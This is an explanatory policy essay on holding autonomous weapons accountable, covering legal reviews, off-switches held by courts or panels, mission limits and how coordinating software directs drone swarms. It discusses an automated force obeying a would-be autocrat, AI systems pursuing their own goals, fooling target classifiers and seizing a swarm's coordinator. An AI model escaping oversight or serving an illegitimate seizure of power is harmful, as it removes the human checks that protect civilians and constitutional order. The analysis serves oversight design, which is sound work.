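# Holding fully autonomous weapons to the law: legal review, off-switches and command responsibility

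## Why an automated force needs its own accountability rules

A fully autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces have used a few such weapons for decades, mostly in narrow roles such as shooting down missiles approaching a warship. Military interest has since moved towards weapons that search for targets over wide areas, and software that directs many of them at once. This raises a legal problem beyond the accuracy of any single weapon, because constitutions, military codes and the law of war restrain an army by acting on the people in it. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd, an officer who passes on an unlawful order may have to answer for it in court, and a legislature can question the generals or cut off their funding. An automated force may have nobody in it to refuse an order, and may carry out whatever its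 controller commands.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has warned that a very small group, or even one person, could come to command ten million autonomous drones, according to Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026). A human army of that size, at about forty soldiers to a platoon, would have some 250,000 platoon commanders, and a leader planning a coup could not be sure that all of them would obey. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that he describes the problem as too few "fingers on the button". Soldiers do carry out unlawful orders, often enough that states have had to legislate about it, but the argument holds as long as some of them refuse and the leader cannot tell beforehand how many.

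### What counts as autonomous

Much of the debate uses definitions from the American policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means attack. Israel's Harpy drone, in service since the early 1990s, finds enemy radars by their emissions and destroys them. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) counts it as arguably autonomous under this definition. More recent claims, such as the Ukrainian account of Russia's V2U drone choosing its own targets, are harder to check.

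A human-supervised weapon, which the department calls "operator-supervised", is still autonomous, but its operators can step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. Missile defences on warships work this way. Laurent Gisel, who heads the weapons unit of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian guardian of the Geneva Conventions, explained in an interview in Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons* that the crew oversees the system but does not approve each shot, because the incoming missile travels too fast.

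A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, though it may steer itself to them. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that dives onto its target and explodes, could keep chasing a target after losing the radio link, but a person had picked that target. The operator may also select a "specific target group", which makes the boundary with full autonomy less clear. The group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not "any tank of this model". Just Security describes a case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. If the swarm then hunts for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is doubtful that a human still selected them.

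A coordinating system is software that assigns targets, routes or tasks to many weapons at once. For example, Lattice, made by the American company Anduril, links the company's Altius drones so that they can track targets and hunt as a group under a single operator. According to Just Security, the Altius can run a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it as human-supervised, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides on every attack. The drone is thus capable of full autonomy but serves as a semi-autonomous weapon because its users choose to run it that way. They could give it more autonomy, perhaps just by changing settings and procedures, and an inspector who examined only the airframe would not notice.

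### Three duties in one attack

States agree that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to these weapons (The Straits Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026). Its main requirements for an attacker are distinction, proportionality and precautions, which a single hypothetical case can explain.

Suppose an army wants to destroy an enemy air-defence radar on the roof of a ferry terminal. Distinction requires the attackers to make sure that the radar is not the harbour's own, and then to aim at it and not at the passengers. Proportionality forbids the attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. That probably rules out a strike at noon, when 200 people are in the terminal, but may not rule one out at three in the morning, when only two cleaners are inside. The law gives no formula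 for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, so a commander has to judge. The attackers must also take feasible precautions to spare civilians, such as waiting for the night, choosing a smaller warhead, or calling off the strike if a delayed ferry docks just beforehand.

If the army instead sends a weapon that homes in on radar signals, the signal it detects is the same at noon as at three in the morning and carries no information about ferries. Gisel raised the risk that such a munition might dive onto a radar mounted on infrastructure that civilians also use. A person therefore has to make the judgement before launch, but as the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2021) points out, that person chooses neither the specific target nor the precise time or place of the attack. A combatant who surrenders or is wounded after activation also gains legal protection, and the weapon may have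 no means of detecting the surrender or injury.

### From the weapon back to the courts

These duties bind people, and people in the military answer to others. In the United States, orders run from the president through the head of the Pentagon and senior commanders to the units. Congress writes the laws and approves the funding, and courts can rule on whether an order was lawful. Setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth proposed in autumn 2026, would involve both the president and Congress. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) explains that the president can create the command on his own authority but must notify Congress within 60 days. The Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander, and the special budget powers that Hegseth wants may need a statute.

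Congress also has auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which in October 2026 published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different Pentagon AI project, out of more than 300. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's own tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the tenets come from a non-binding memo. But the survey is typical of legislative oversight, in which auditors ask questions, publish what they learn and make recommendations over a period of months.

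Every link in this chain depends on human beings, so it can sometimes still work when one of them fails. When a court rules a military operation unlawful, the ruling reaches a commander, who tells the troops to stop. If the commander withholds the ruling, the troops may hear of it anyway, and some of them will put down their weapons. If a coordinating system and 5,000 drones replace the troops, there is no one below the commander to hear of the ruling and stop fighting.

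### Amodei's proposal of June 2026

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (dated 10 June 2026 by Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026), Amodei proposed that autonomous weapons, "and especially any autonomous systems that coordinate or direct them", should have to respond to constitutional and command accountability instead of blindly following orders. His examples of that accountability are court orders, legislation and "accountability to senior human overseers". An overseer is any person or body entitled to limit, stop or review the weapon's use, such as a commander, senior civilian, review panel, court or legislature.

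He then names two ways to bring this about, which could be combined. A "suitably-designed legal review panel or the judicial branch" could control an off-switch, a mechanism that lets someone outside the system make it stop attacking. Developers could also train the systems themselves "to seek out and respond to legitimate oversight authority".

Amodei's proposal is only two sentences long, in a list of ideas he thinks governments should consider. He does not explain how a judge's order would reach a drone when the enemy is jamming its radio link, or whom the system should obey when the court and the president disagree. He wants the rule because a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders and let a government entrench itself in power, whereas professionally trained humans "are more likely to object".

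Amodei is not a neutral party. In his February *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to put its models on the US government's classified networks, and that the military used its model Claude for intelligence analysis and simulation, among other things. The company would not let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. By March the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), which also announced a court challenge. Axios expected critics of the June essay to accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The suspicion has some basis on this point, because a duty to train weapons software to recognise legitimate authority would probably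 favour companies that already specialise in such training, though that doesn't show that the rule is bad.

His reasons also changed. In February he objected that present AI systems are too unreliable to run such weapons, but the June proposal deals with a perfectly reliable system controlled by the wrong people.

### Disobedient and over-obedient weapons

A weapon can depart from its orders or faithfully carry out unlawful ones, and these are separate failures. Amodei made a similar division for AI in general in an earlier essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He listed AI systems that act on their own goals as one risk and a compliant AI used by someone seizing power as another.

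Peter Maurer, then president of the ICRC, gave a good example of the disobedient weapon in a 2021 speech, *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*. A weapon's sensor reacts to civilian buses because they are shaped much like military transports. The weapon begins to strike every bus over a wide area, and its user cannot deactivate it. Nobody intended this. Testing the sensor on buses beforehand would help, as would limiting the weapon to a smaller area. A stop command would help most, because the user would send it on seeing the first burning bus.

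Suppose a president whose term has expired orders 5,000 armed drones to keep the legislature from meeting, and the supreme court rules the order unlawful. The drones distinguish legislators from passers-by with 99.9 per cent accuracy, and their stop command takes effect within two seconds. The stop command does not help, because only the president's own staff can send it. The accuracy makes the legislators less safe, because it helps the drones single them out.

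An off-switch held by someone other than the person giving the orders, such as a judge, could help, as could a system that refuses unlawful orders. Neither does much to protect buses carrying civilians. A judge may not hear of an attack until the next day, and a system trained to refuse attacks on civilians will still attack a bus that its sensor has labelled a troop carrier. The two remedies can also conflict, because a weapon able to refuse unlawful orders may one day refuse a lawful one, such as an order to stop.

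American policy deals mostly with weapons that act against their commanders' intentions. The Department of Defense's directive is meant to minimise "unintended engagements", which it defines as force against people or objects that "commanders or operators did not intend to be the targets". That definition excludes a massacre the commander intended. The directive also instructs those who authorise or operate the weapons to follow the law of war, but in the case of the president whose term has expired, these are the people giving or passing on the unlawful order.

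### Prohibit them or govern them

All this assumes that states will have such weapons, and many people think they should not. The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people, and strict rules for the rest. Its *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (blog post, 3 December 2026) again urges the ban on weapons that target people. The reasoning is partly legal, based on cases like the ferry terminal and the surrendering soldier, and partly moral. Such a weapon, Gisel said, reduces human beings to sensor data, and a machine process then decides who lives. The United Nations human rights office also fears that without a prohibition these weapons will become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminal organisations, as the Turkish broadcaster A News reported in November 2026.

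The opposing view starts from defence, where no crew can approve each shot against a salvo of fast missiles. Jaura (2026), otherwise critical of such weapons in *When Machines Decide Who Dies*, concedes that a drone that keeps going after losing contact with its operator is useful wherever the enemy jams radio signals. Amodei thinks that democracies may need fully autonomous weapons against adversaries like Russia in its invasion of Ukraine, and concludes that law must govern them. Some supporters go further and argue that the weapons would make war more humane because they would be more precise than soldiers and free of fear and vengeance, a case summarised in Reuters' *Red Cross sounds alarm over use of 'killer robots' in future wars* (2019). That is so far a forecast, because there is hardly any record of whether the weapons spare civilians. The Straits Times reported in August 2026 that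 fully autonomous weapons were not known to have attacked human targets.

Russia and the United States hold a third position, that existing law is enough and a new treaty is unnecessary. Amodei disagrees, since he accepts the weapons but wants new rules for them. In November 2026 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave government experts two more years to develop the experts' agreed text, and left open whether it will ever be binding. A News reports that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN committee a month earlier, but the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal.

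Supporters of a ban and supporters of regulation need many of the same tools. The ICRC's proposed ban would still allow warship defences and other weapons aimed at objects, and someone must be able to stop those. A ban by itself also wouldn't do much to stop a president whose term has expired, who might need only new software to turn the army's anti-tank drones on people. The case for regulation, meanwhile, depends on engineering that may not work. If nobody can build an off-switch that survives jamming, or train a system to tell a court order from a forgery, then people who accept autonomous weapons only if they can be controlled will find it hard to argue against a ban.

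## Reviewing a weapon's legality before it is fielded

In a legal review, a state examines whether it could use a new weapon lawfully. States can apply this check earlier than an off-switch, while the weapon is still a design, a prototype or a product in a manufacturer's catalogue. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires any party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

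The Protocol has more than 170 parties, including Russia, China and Ukraine, but not the United States, Israel, India or Turkey, which all build armed drones. *Taming Killer Robots* (Cook, 2019) reports a widely held view that the duty has become customary law and so binds every state. The United States instead conducts its reviews as a matter of policy. According to *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026), the Pentagon has reviewed weapons against the law of war since 1974, and its Directive 5000.01 now requires it to. A government can change a directive much more easily than a treaty.

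### From the file to the verdict

Reviewers first establish what the weapon is and what the armed forces want it for. They then check whether a treaty bans that kind of weapon, as one bans lasers designed to blind people. If no treaty does, they apply the general rules, which require that the weapon not cause unnecessary suffering and that its users be able to aim it at a specific military objective and limit its effects. A weapon that fails any of these tests is unlawful everywhere. If it passes, reviewers must still work out whether it would be unlawful in certain places or against certain targets.

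Reviewers can therefore approve the weapon, reject it, or approve it with restrictions. For autonomous weapons, the restrictions will often matter most. For example, the munition that homes in on radar signals and might hit a ferry terminal may be accurate enough against radars in a desert, so the reviewers could allow it there and forbid it within five kilometres of a port.

Some critics think that no fully autonomous weapon should get that far. Human Rights Watch, as summarised by Cook, argued that only their intentions distinguish fighters without uniforms from civilians, and that a machine cannot read intentions. The law-of-war specialists Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher replied that these are just the latest generation of weapons and that states should judge them one by one. The objection is strong for a weapon that hunts people in a city but weak for one that hunts submarines,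 which favours judging them one by one, even if states end up rejecting many of them.

Article 36 has two limits that matter for an automated force. Reviewers consider only a weapon's normal, expected use, because an army can misuse any weapon. The article also requires them to apply international law, but not to consider the state's own constitution. Drones that a president could turn on the legislature might therefore pass easily. A state that wants its reviewers to ask whether a weapon will stop when a court orders it to has to add that question to their mandate.

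### What the software changes

A soldier using a rifle has to recognise civilians, so a review of the rifle doesn't cover that ability. In an autonomous weapon, software does part of the soldier's work, so the reviewers have to judge the software. They can only judge it for particular surroundings, because a program that finds tanks reliably in snow may be useless in a scrapyard.

For an artillery shell, reviewers want to know the blast radius and how many shells fail to explode. For an autonomous weapon, they also need to know what the software mistakes for a target, how often, and in what weather and light, as well as what the weapon does when it loses contact with its operator. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, has produced a field manual that could help. It contains realistic scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, with legal questions for each. UNODA, the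 UN's disarmament office, lists a preview of the manual in March 2026.

Even good test results leave doubts. Schraagen (2024), in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, points out that small changes to an image can fool the neural networks that classify it, and that nobody can follow calculations with tens of millions of parameters. He concludes that certifiers need systems that can explain their results. However, according to Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, which relays a Washington Post report, in September 2026 American and Russian negotiators secured the removal of the requirement in the experts' text that the weapons be "predictable" and "reliable".

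Reviewers also have to decide what counts as part of the weapon. If a coordinating system chooses the targets and assigns them to individual drones, a review of the drone alone will miss the most important decisions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. The American directive on autonomous weapons leaves this unclear, since it does not apply to autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and a developer could say that its program only allocates tasks. It is safer to review the drones and the coordinating system together, in the combination that the army will use, because an update to the coordinating system can change what 5,000 drones attack without changing the drones' own code.

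### Which updates need a fresh review

Developers can retrain a targeting program in days, whereas ships and guns change slowly. Armies have good reason to want retraining, because a model trained on last spring's images may not recognise this autumn's camouflage. Wood and Hamilton warn that testing one version can take longer than developing the next, and that small changes to the training data can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace.

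Reviewing every update would be safest, but the delays could leave soldiers with software that the enemy has learned to fool. If a developer releases an update every two weeks and each review takes ten days, the latest version is under review more than two-thirds of the time. The alternative is to review only important changes, as the Department of Defense does under Directive 3000.09. A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that it falls outside the earlier approval.

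The list is sensible, but someone has to decide what "substantially" means, and often it will be the people who want to ship the update. Small changes also add up. Suppose an update needs no review if it raises the rate of mistaken identifications by no more than a tenth. Seven updates that each raise the rate by a tenth would almost double it without a review. Reviewers can prevent this by comparing each version with the one they approved rather than with the previous version.

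The comparison requires good records, and a Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September 2026 offers a partial template for them. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, teams that use AI to write or test software must record the models, versions and significant datasets involved, and a human must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Reviewers of an autonomous weapon would want the same kind of record for the targeting model itself.

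### Weapons that keep learning

Most AI systems are static, meaning they stop learning before use, but a continual learning system keeps updating itself from new data in the field. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* explains that this undermines a one-time approval, because the certificate describes how the weapon behaved under given conditions on a given date, and the weapon has since changed. The enemy can also influence how it changes by using camouflage and deception to distort the data it learns from. According to the article, the recent attacks in Ukraine that it describes did not involve such weapons, so the problem still lies mostly ahead.

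If 500 drones each learn from their own flights, the army soon has 500 slightly different weapons, none of which the reviewers have examined. The article recommends limits on where and when such systems operate, continuous monitoring, and reassessment when their behaviour changes. Many drones will be difficult to monitor, because one that destroys itself in its attack cannot be inspected afterwards, and one that has lost its radio link cannot send back a record.

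A stricter rule would forbid learning in the field. The drones would collect data, engineers would retrain the model at a base, and the army would release it as a fixed version that reviewers can test. Reviewers would then handle continual learning as a series of ordinary updates, but a new enemy decoy would keep working until the next update. A compromise would let the weapon adapt its navigation to wind and jamming but freeze the part that recognises targets. This works only if the developer has kept the two functions separate, which is difficult when a single neural network does both.

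A state could still approve a weapon that learns to recognise new targets, but its reviewers would have to vouch for a training process and for software that does not yet exist. It is hard to see how they could do that with present testing methods for a weapon used anywhere near civilians.

### The Pentagon's senior review

In addition to the legal review, the United States requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding, under Defense Department Directive 3000.09. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, must agree both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also agree to the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment to the second. The department's general counsel helps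 coordinate the legal review of these weapons.

The Department of Defense exempts four groups of weapons from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously
- human-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, and that target objects
- human-supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by targeting objects
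- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

The first exemption depends on intention, so a drone with the Altius's abilities could avoid the senior review as long as an operator chooses every target. If its users later switch to full autonomy, the directive treats the drone as a modified weapon that needs approval. The department must document each exemption before development and again before fielding, so an auditor could at least request the records.

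The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review. That division is reasonable, although urgent needs will arise often in a war where autonomous weapons matter, so the senior review could be waived frequently.

It is unclear how long the procedure will last. The Congressional Research Service (2026) dates the directive to 2012 and its latest update to January 2023. On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed a memorandum known as NSPM-11, which, according to CSIS, gave the defense secretary 90 days to issue an update and requires yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new text was public by early December. Wood and Hamilton, writing three weeks after the deadline, still treated the 2023 version as the current rule. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare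 Command* (Vincent, 2026), which describes the department's plan to have its new command working by October 2027, does not mention a replacement either.

A memo on counter-drone weapons that Hegseth signed on 28 September may show where policy on weapons reviews is heading. According to the department's press release, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the memo generally limits legal reviews to ten days once the lawyers have the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that an official who rejects a request to use such a weapon must sign an explanation, and that commanders should weigh the risk of delay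 as well as the risk of using the weapon.

Much of this is sound, particularly for weapons that shoot down drones over a base. Delays do lead to deaths, and two services don't both need to examine the same jammer. But if officials must sign an explanation only when they refuse a weapon, busy ones will tend to approve. For a weapon that attacks vehicles on roads, approval should require a longer explanation than refusal.

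### Who should sit on the panel

In many countries, military lawyers within the defence ministry or armed services do the reviews. They have security clearances, can call the engineers, and know how soldiers will really use the weapon. But they work for the institution that wants the weapon, and a lawyer who delays a project the general staff favours may be passed over for promotion. Most lawyers also need help to judge whether a developer's test results are meaningful.

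Mixed committees deal with the second weakness better than the first. Sweden has had one since the 1970s, a delegation of experts in law, military affairs, medicine and weapons technology. Belgium set up a similar committee in 2002 to advise the chief of defence. Doctors sit on such committees because reviewers used to worry most about the wounds that a new bullet or explosive would cause. A committee for autonomous weapons would need a machine-learning engineer at least as much as a doctor, and probably someone who knows what ordinary traffic looks like in the places where the army expects to fight.

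A stronger safeguard would be to have an independent panel, like the one Amodei suggested for the off-switch, approve the weapons before they are fielded. A legislature might appoint retired judges, former officers and engineers for fixed terms, clear them to see secret test data, and make their approval binding. Whether they could also halt weapons already in use is a separate question. Their independence would matter most when the government itself is the danger, because everyone who conducts the Pentagon's senior review answers to the president.

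An independent panel would have drawbacks. It would rely on the ministry and the manufacturers for nearly all its evidence, and a government that disliked its decisions could leave seats empty. More people would also know the weapon's weaknesses. The workload might be the biggest problem. An army with 40 autonomous systems, each updated every two weeks, would produce 1,040 updates a year, or 20 a week, which is more than a part-time panel of judges could read.

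Wood and Hamilton propose to save time by placing legal and operational advisers inside defence firms, where they can find problems while they are cheap to fix. They argue that a review that begins only when the weapon is ready can force the firm to redo every version it has built on a defect. The advisers would help only where a company wants them and would add no oversight. That is acceptable as long as somebody else gives the final approval, because an adviser who has spent a year improving a design will find it hard to reject.

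The designs can be combined. Advisers could work with the developer, and military lawyers could handle routine updates within days. The independent panel would decide on first approvals and on major changes, such as new targets or a new environment. It should also be able to inspect any routine update, so that the lawyers cannot bypass it by classing everything as minor. If one update in 20 reached the panel, it would review one a week.

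### A drone approved for fields gets an update for towns

Suppose a panel has approved a drone for use in open country. The drone circles over an area of 25 square kilometres for up to 40 minutes, recognises armoured vehicles by camera and dives onto them. The manufacturer now offers an update, trained on street scenes, for use in towns. Directive 3000.09 would almost certainly require a new senior review, since both the algorithm and the environment have changed.

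The panel should first ask how many civilian vehicles the drone will encounter. If the old software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 2,000 for an armoured one, and the drone encounters about ten per mission over open country, it will make this mistake about once in 200 missions. Over a town, where it encounters 1,000 per mission, it will make the mistake once every two missions on average. Even if the update has halved the error rate, as the manufacturer says, the drone would still misidentify a civilian vehicle about once every four missions over a town. To make mistakes as rarely there as the old software did over open country, the updated software would need an error rate of one in 200,000, and proving that would take a very large test.

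The panel must also find out which vehicles the software confuses. A program that keeps mistaking refuse lorries for troop carriers is worse than one whose mistakes are spread evenly over all traffic, because the same lorries come down the same streets every morning. Armoured ambulances need a separate test, since the law protects them even if the software correctly identifies them as armoured. Enemy soldiers may learn to park beside buses or put plywood turrets on vans. The panel should also have the manufacturer repeat the old tests in open country, because a model retrained on streets can get worse in fields.

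Even if the weapon's recognition were perfect, a commander would have to judge proportionality shortly before each attack, as at the ferry terminal. The panel cannot make that judgment months ahead for a street it has never seen.

On these figures the panel should refuse to let the drone choose its own targets in inhabited towns. It could still approve a mode in which an operator confirms each target, provided that the operator has enough time and a clear enough picture to say no. It might also allow autonomous attacks in a district that civilians have left, with conditions such as these:

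- the drone searches no more than one square kilometre, for at most ten minutes
- a commander confirms from images less than an hour old that the district is still empty
- the army uses only the exact software version that the panel tested
- the approval lapses after 90 days unless the panel has seen the footage from every attack and renews it

The counter-drone memo already provides for conditional and time-limited approvals, so the Pentagon would not need to create a new kind of approval. But crews can still end up using a weapon outside those conditions. People may return to a district that looked empty an hour earlier, or a unit under fire may load the town software in a town the panel never considered. Some limits should therefore be built into the software so that a tired crew cannot overlook them.

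### Secret and self-administered

There is no complete register of weapons reviews. Published estimates have put the number of states known to have a regular review procedure at about twenty or fewer, a small fraction of the Protocol's parties. Other states may review weapons without announcing it, but a state that has never set up a procedure probably reviews few of them.

Critics object that even the states with a review procedure examine their own weapons in private. Outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers ever reject one. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as largely unforthcoming in June 2026.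 That month, Senator Ruben Gallego sent the Pentagon a letter with two questions that a reviewer should have answered: what protects civilians in host countries from autonomous weapons, and how the Pentagon would stop adversaries from manipulating the weapons into causing civilian harm or friendly fire.

Defenders of the reviews reply that they are the only legal check that comes before any harm. A court martial or a war crimes trial begins after people have died, whereas a reviewer who finds the refuse lorries in the test results can save the crews. The review also leaves a document that investigators can later demand, showing who approved the weapon and what warnings they had read. These are good reasons to hold reviews, but they do little to justify keeping them secret.

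Some secrecy is necessary, because an enemy that knew which vehicles the software fails to recognise would know how to disguise its tanks. But a ministry could publish its procedure, the membership of its panel, and the number of weapons and updates it approved, restricted and rejected each year without revealing such details. A few legislators with security clearance could read the full files. If twelve years of reviews had produced 300 approvals and no rejections, they would have reason to question how strict the reviews were.

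## Setting limits on a mission and on the software that directs many weapons

Once reviewers have approved an autonomous weapon for certain places and targets, a commander has to decide what it may do on each mission. If the commander approves each attack, the weapon becomes semi-autonomous in practice. The commander can instead limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks before launch, and set the conditions under which the weapon must stop.

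### A sample authorisation

Suppose a battalion expects enemy tanks to cross a river at night and sends 30 drones to the far bank. Its commander might sign this authorisation:

| Limit | Setting | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Target types | Tracked armoured vehicles of two listed models; no people, no wheeled vehicles, nothing marked with a red cross or red crescent | Attacks on lorries, buses, ambulances and infantry |
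| Area | 4 km by 2 km on the north bank, except within 500 metres of the clinic | A drone following a tank into the next town |
| Duration | 02:00 to 02:40 | Attacks after morning traffic starts, when the commander's information is out of date |
| Number | Six attacks in total | A sensor fault leading to dozens of strikes |
| Stopping conditions | More than five civilian vehicles in ten minutes, or 20 seconds without a reliable position | Attacks in a situation the commander did not foresee |
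| Signature | Name of the officer who set the limits | Doubt afterwards about who judged the attacks lawful |

The town drone mistook one civilian vehicle in 2,000 for an armoured one. At that rate, if 20 civilian vehicles pass through the area in those 40 minutes, the software should make this mistake about once in 100 such missions. But the rate comes from tests, and the enemy may since have done something that the tests did not cover.

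The limit on the number of attacks still works if the software starts mistaking every tractor for a tank, because the drones can destroy at most six tractors. The limits on area and duration rely on a position and a clock, which software reads more reliably than it recognizes targets in pictures, although an enemy can fake satellite navigation signals. A commander who distrusts the target recognition should therefore tighten the other limits first.

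The commander has to judge in advance whether every attack the authorisation allows would be proportionate. The commander can do this by imagining the worst case, such as a tank parked against an occupied farmhouse. If that attack would be unlawful, the commander should shrink the area or exclude the farmhouse.

Tight limits also have a drawback, since a seventh tank would get across the river. Busy staffs will be tempted to authorise operations over 100 square kilometres for 24 hours to avoid writing a new authorisation every hour, but this leaves the commander with little idea of what the drones will encounter.

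### Stop or ask

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete their attacks within a timeframe, an area and other constraints that match the intentions of the commander and operator. A system that cannot do so must end the attack or "obtain additional operator input before continuing". Before formal development, the officials who conduct the senior review must verify that the design meets this requirement.

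If one of the 30 drones begins a pursuit at 02:39 and needs 90 seconds to reach its tank, it must break off or request permission to continue. If the enemy is jamming its radio, it can only break off. The rule is therefore strictest under jamming, which is when armies most want autonomy. The rule also depends on the drone detecting that it has reached a limit, and a drone that has accepted a false satellite position may calculate that it is still inside its area.

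The 2012 version of the directive limited only the duration of an attack, as Scharre (2023) pointed out in a commentary for the Center for a New American Security. The 2023 version added the area and the other constraints. It also softened the requirement for testing, which must now "provide sufficient confidence" that the weapon will behave this way, rather than "ensure" it.

The directive sets no maximum for any of the limits, so a commander can comply with it while intending the drones to hunt across a whole province for a week. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for leaving key terms ambiguous. The requirement that people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" is open to many readings. A service could settle part of this by setting a maximum area and duration for each weapon and requiring a more senior officer to sign for anything beyond them.

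### How a coordinating system chooses who attacks what

With 30 drones, somebody or something has to stop all of them from diving on the first tank. In a centralised design, one computer does this, perhaps in a command vehicle or an aircraft:

1. The drones send it their positions and what their cameras have detected.
2. It merges the reports, so that a tank seen by four drones appears only once on its map.
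3. It discards everything outside the authorised target types, area and time.
4. It compares the possible pairings of drones and targets by distance, battery and warhead, and picks the best combination.
5. It proposes the attacks to an operator or, in autonomous operation, orders them.
6. After each attack it reduces the number of attacks remaining and assigns the other drones again.

A central computer is most useful in the fourth step. Suppose drone A is one kilometre from the first tank and two from the second, while drone B is two kilometres from the first and five from the second. If A takes the nearest tank, B has to fly five kilometres, and together they fly six. A central computer with all the distances can send A to the second tank and B to the first, which reduces the total to four.

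In a decentralised design, every drone carries the map and the rules, and the drones divide the targets among themselves. One common method is an auction. Each drone bids for the targets it can reach, bidding higher for closer ones, and passes the bids to its neighbours. A drone that receives a higher bid for its target gives up that target and tries another. This continues until the assignments stop changing. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a well-known version in 2009. In a simple auction, A would win the first tank and B would make the five-kilometre flight. The army accepts this inefficiency because the enemy can no longer stop the whole group by destroying one computer.

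Merging reports can also multiply mistakes. The estimate of one error in 100 missions assumed that the software judges each vehicle once. If all 30 drones judge every vehicle, their errors are independent, and the coordinator acts on any single report, the chance of mistaking a given civilian vehicle rises from 0.05 per cent to about 1.5 per cent. With 20 such vehicles, that means about three mistakes in every ten missions. Requiring two drones to agree would reduce these mistakes, but by less than if errors were independent, because drones running the same software tend to misjudge the same vehicles.

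### When controlling the coordinator controls the weapons

In the centralised design, whoever can log into the central computer controls the drones only if the drones accept tasks from nowhere else and cannot attack without a task. Many armies will want a fallback mode in which a drone that loses contact carries on alone. An overseer who takes over the central computer will then control only the drones still receiving its commands, and switching it off may trigger the fallback.

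Each drone can also store its own copy of the limits and check every task against them. If an intruder takes control of the coordinator and orders the 30 drones to a city 60 kilometres away, they will reject the order because the city is outside their permitted area. This protects against hackers and software faults, but not against a president whose term has expired, if the president's staff can sign a new authorisation that adds the parliament building to the permitted area.

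A decentralised group of drones has no central computer to seize or to serve with a court order. Authority lies in the rules that all the drones carry, and with whoever can load new rules. While the drones are in the air, a change to the rules has to pass from one drone to the next, and some may never receive it.

Shared limits also become harder to keep. If a hill divides the 30 drones into two groups that cannot communicate, each group may carry out six attacks, and the commander gets 12 instead of six. One solution is to give six of the drones a permit for one attack each before launch and let the others only search. The limit then holds without radio contact, though all six drones with permits may end up on the opposite side of the hill from the targets.

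### Programmes in the United States and Ukraine

The Pentagon is buying small drones faster than it can train people to fly them one by one. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Taps 5 Winners in Drone Dominance Lethality Challenge* describes a $1 billion programme to field more than 200,000 low-cost drones by 2027, with orders for 30,000 after the first contest between manufacturers. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that the department planned to buy about 60,000 after the second. The Pentagon is buying airframes, and most of them need not be autonomous, but buying so many creates the demand for systems to coordinate them.

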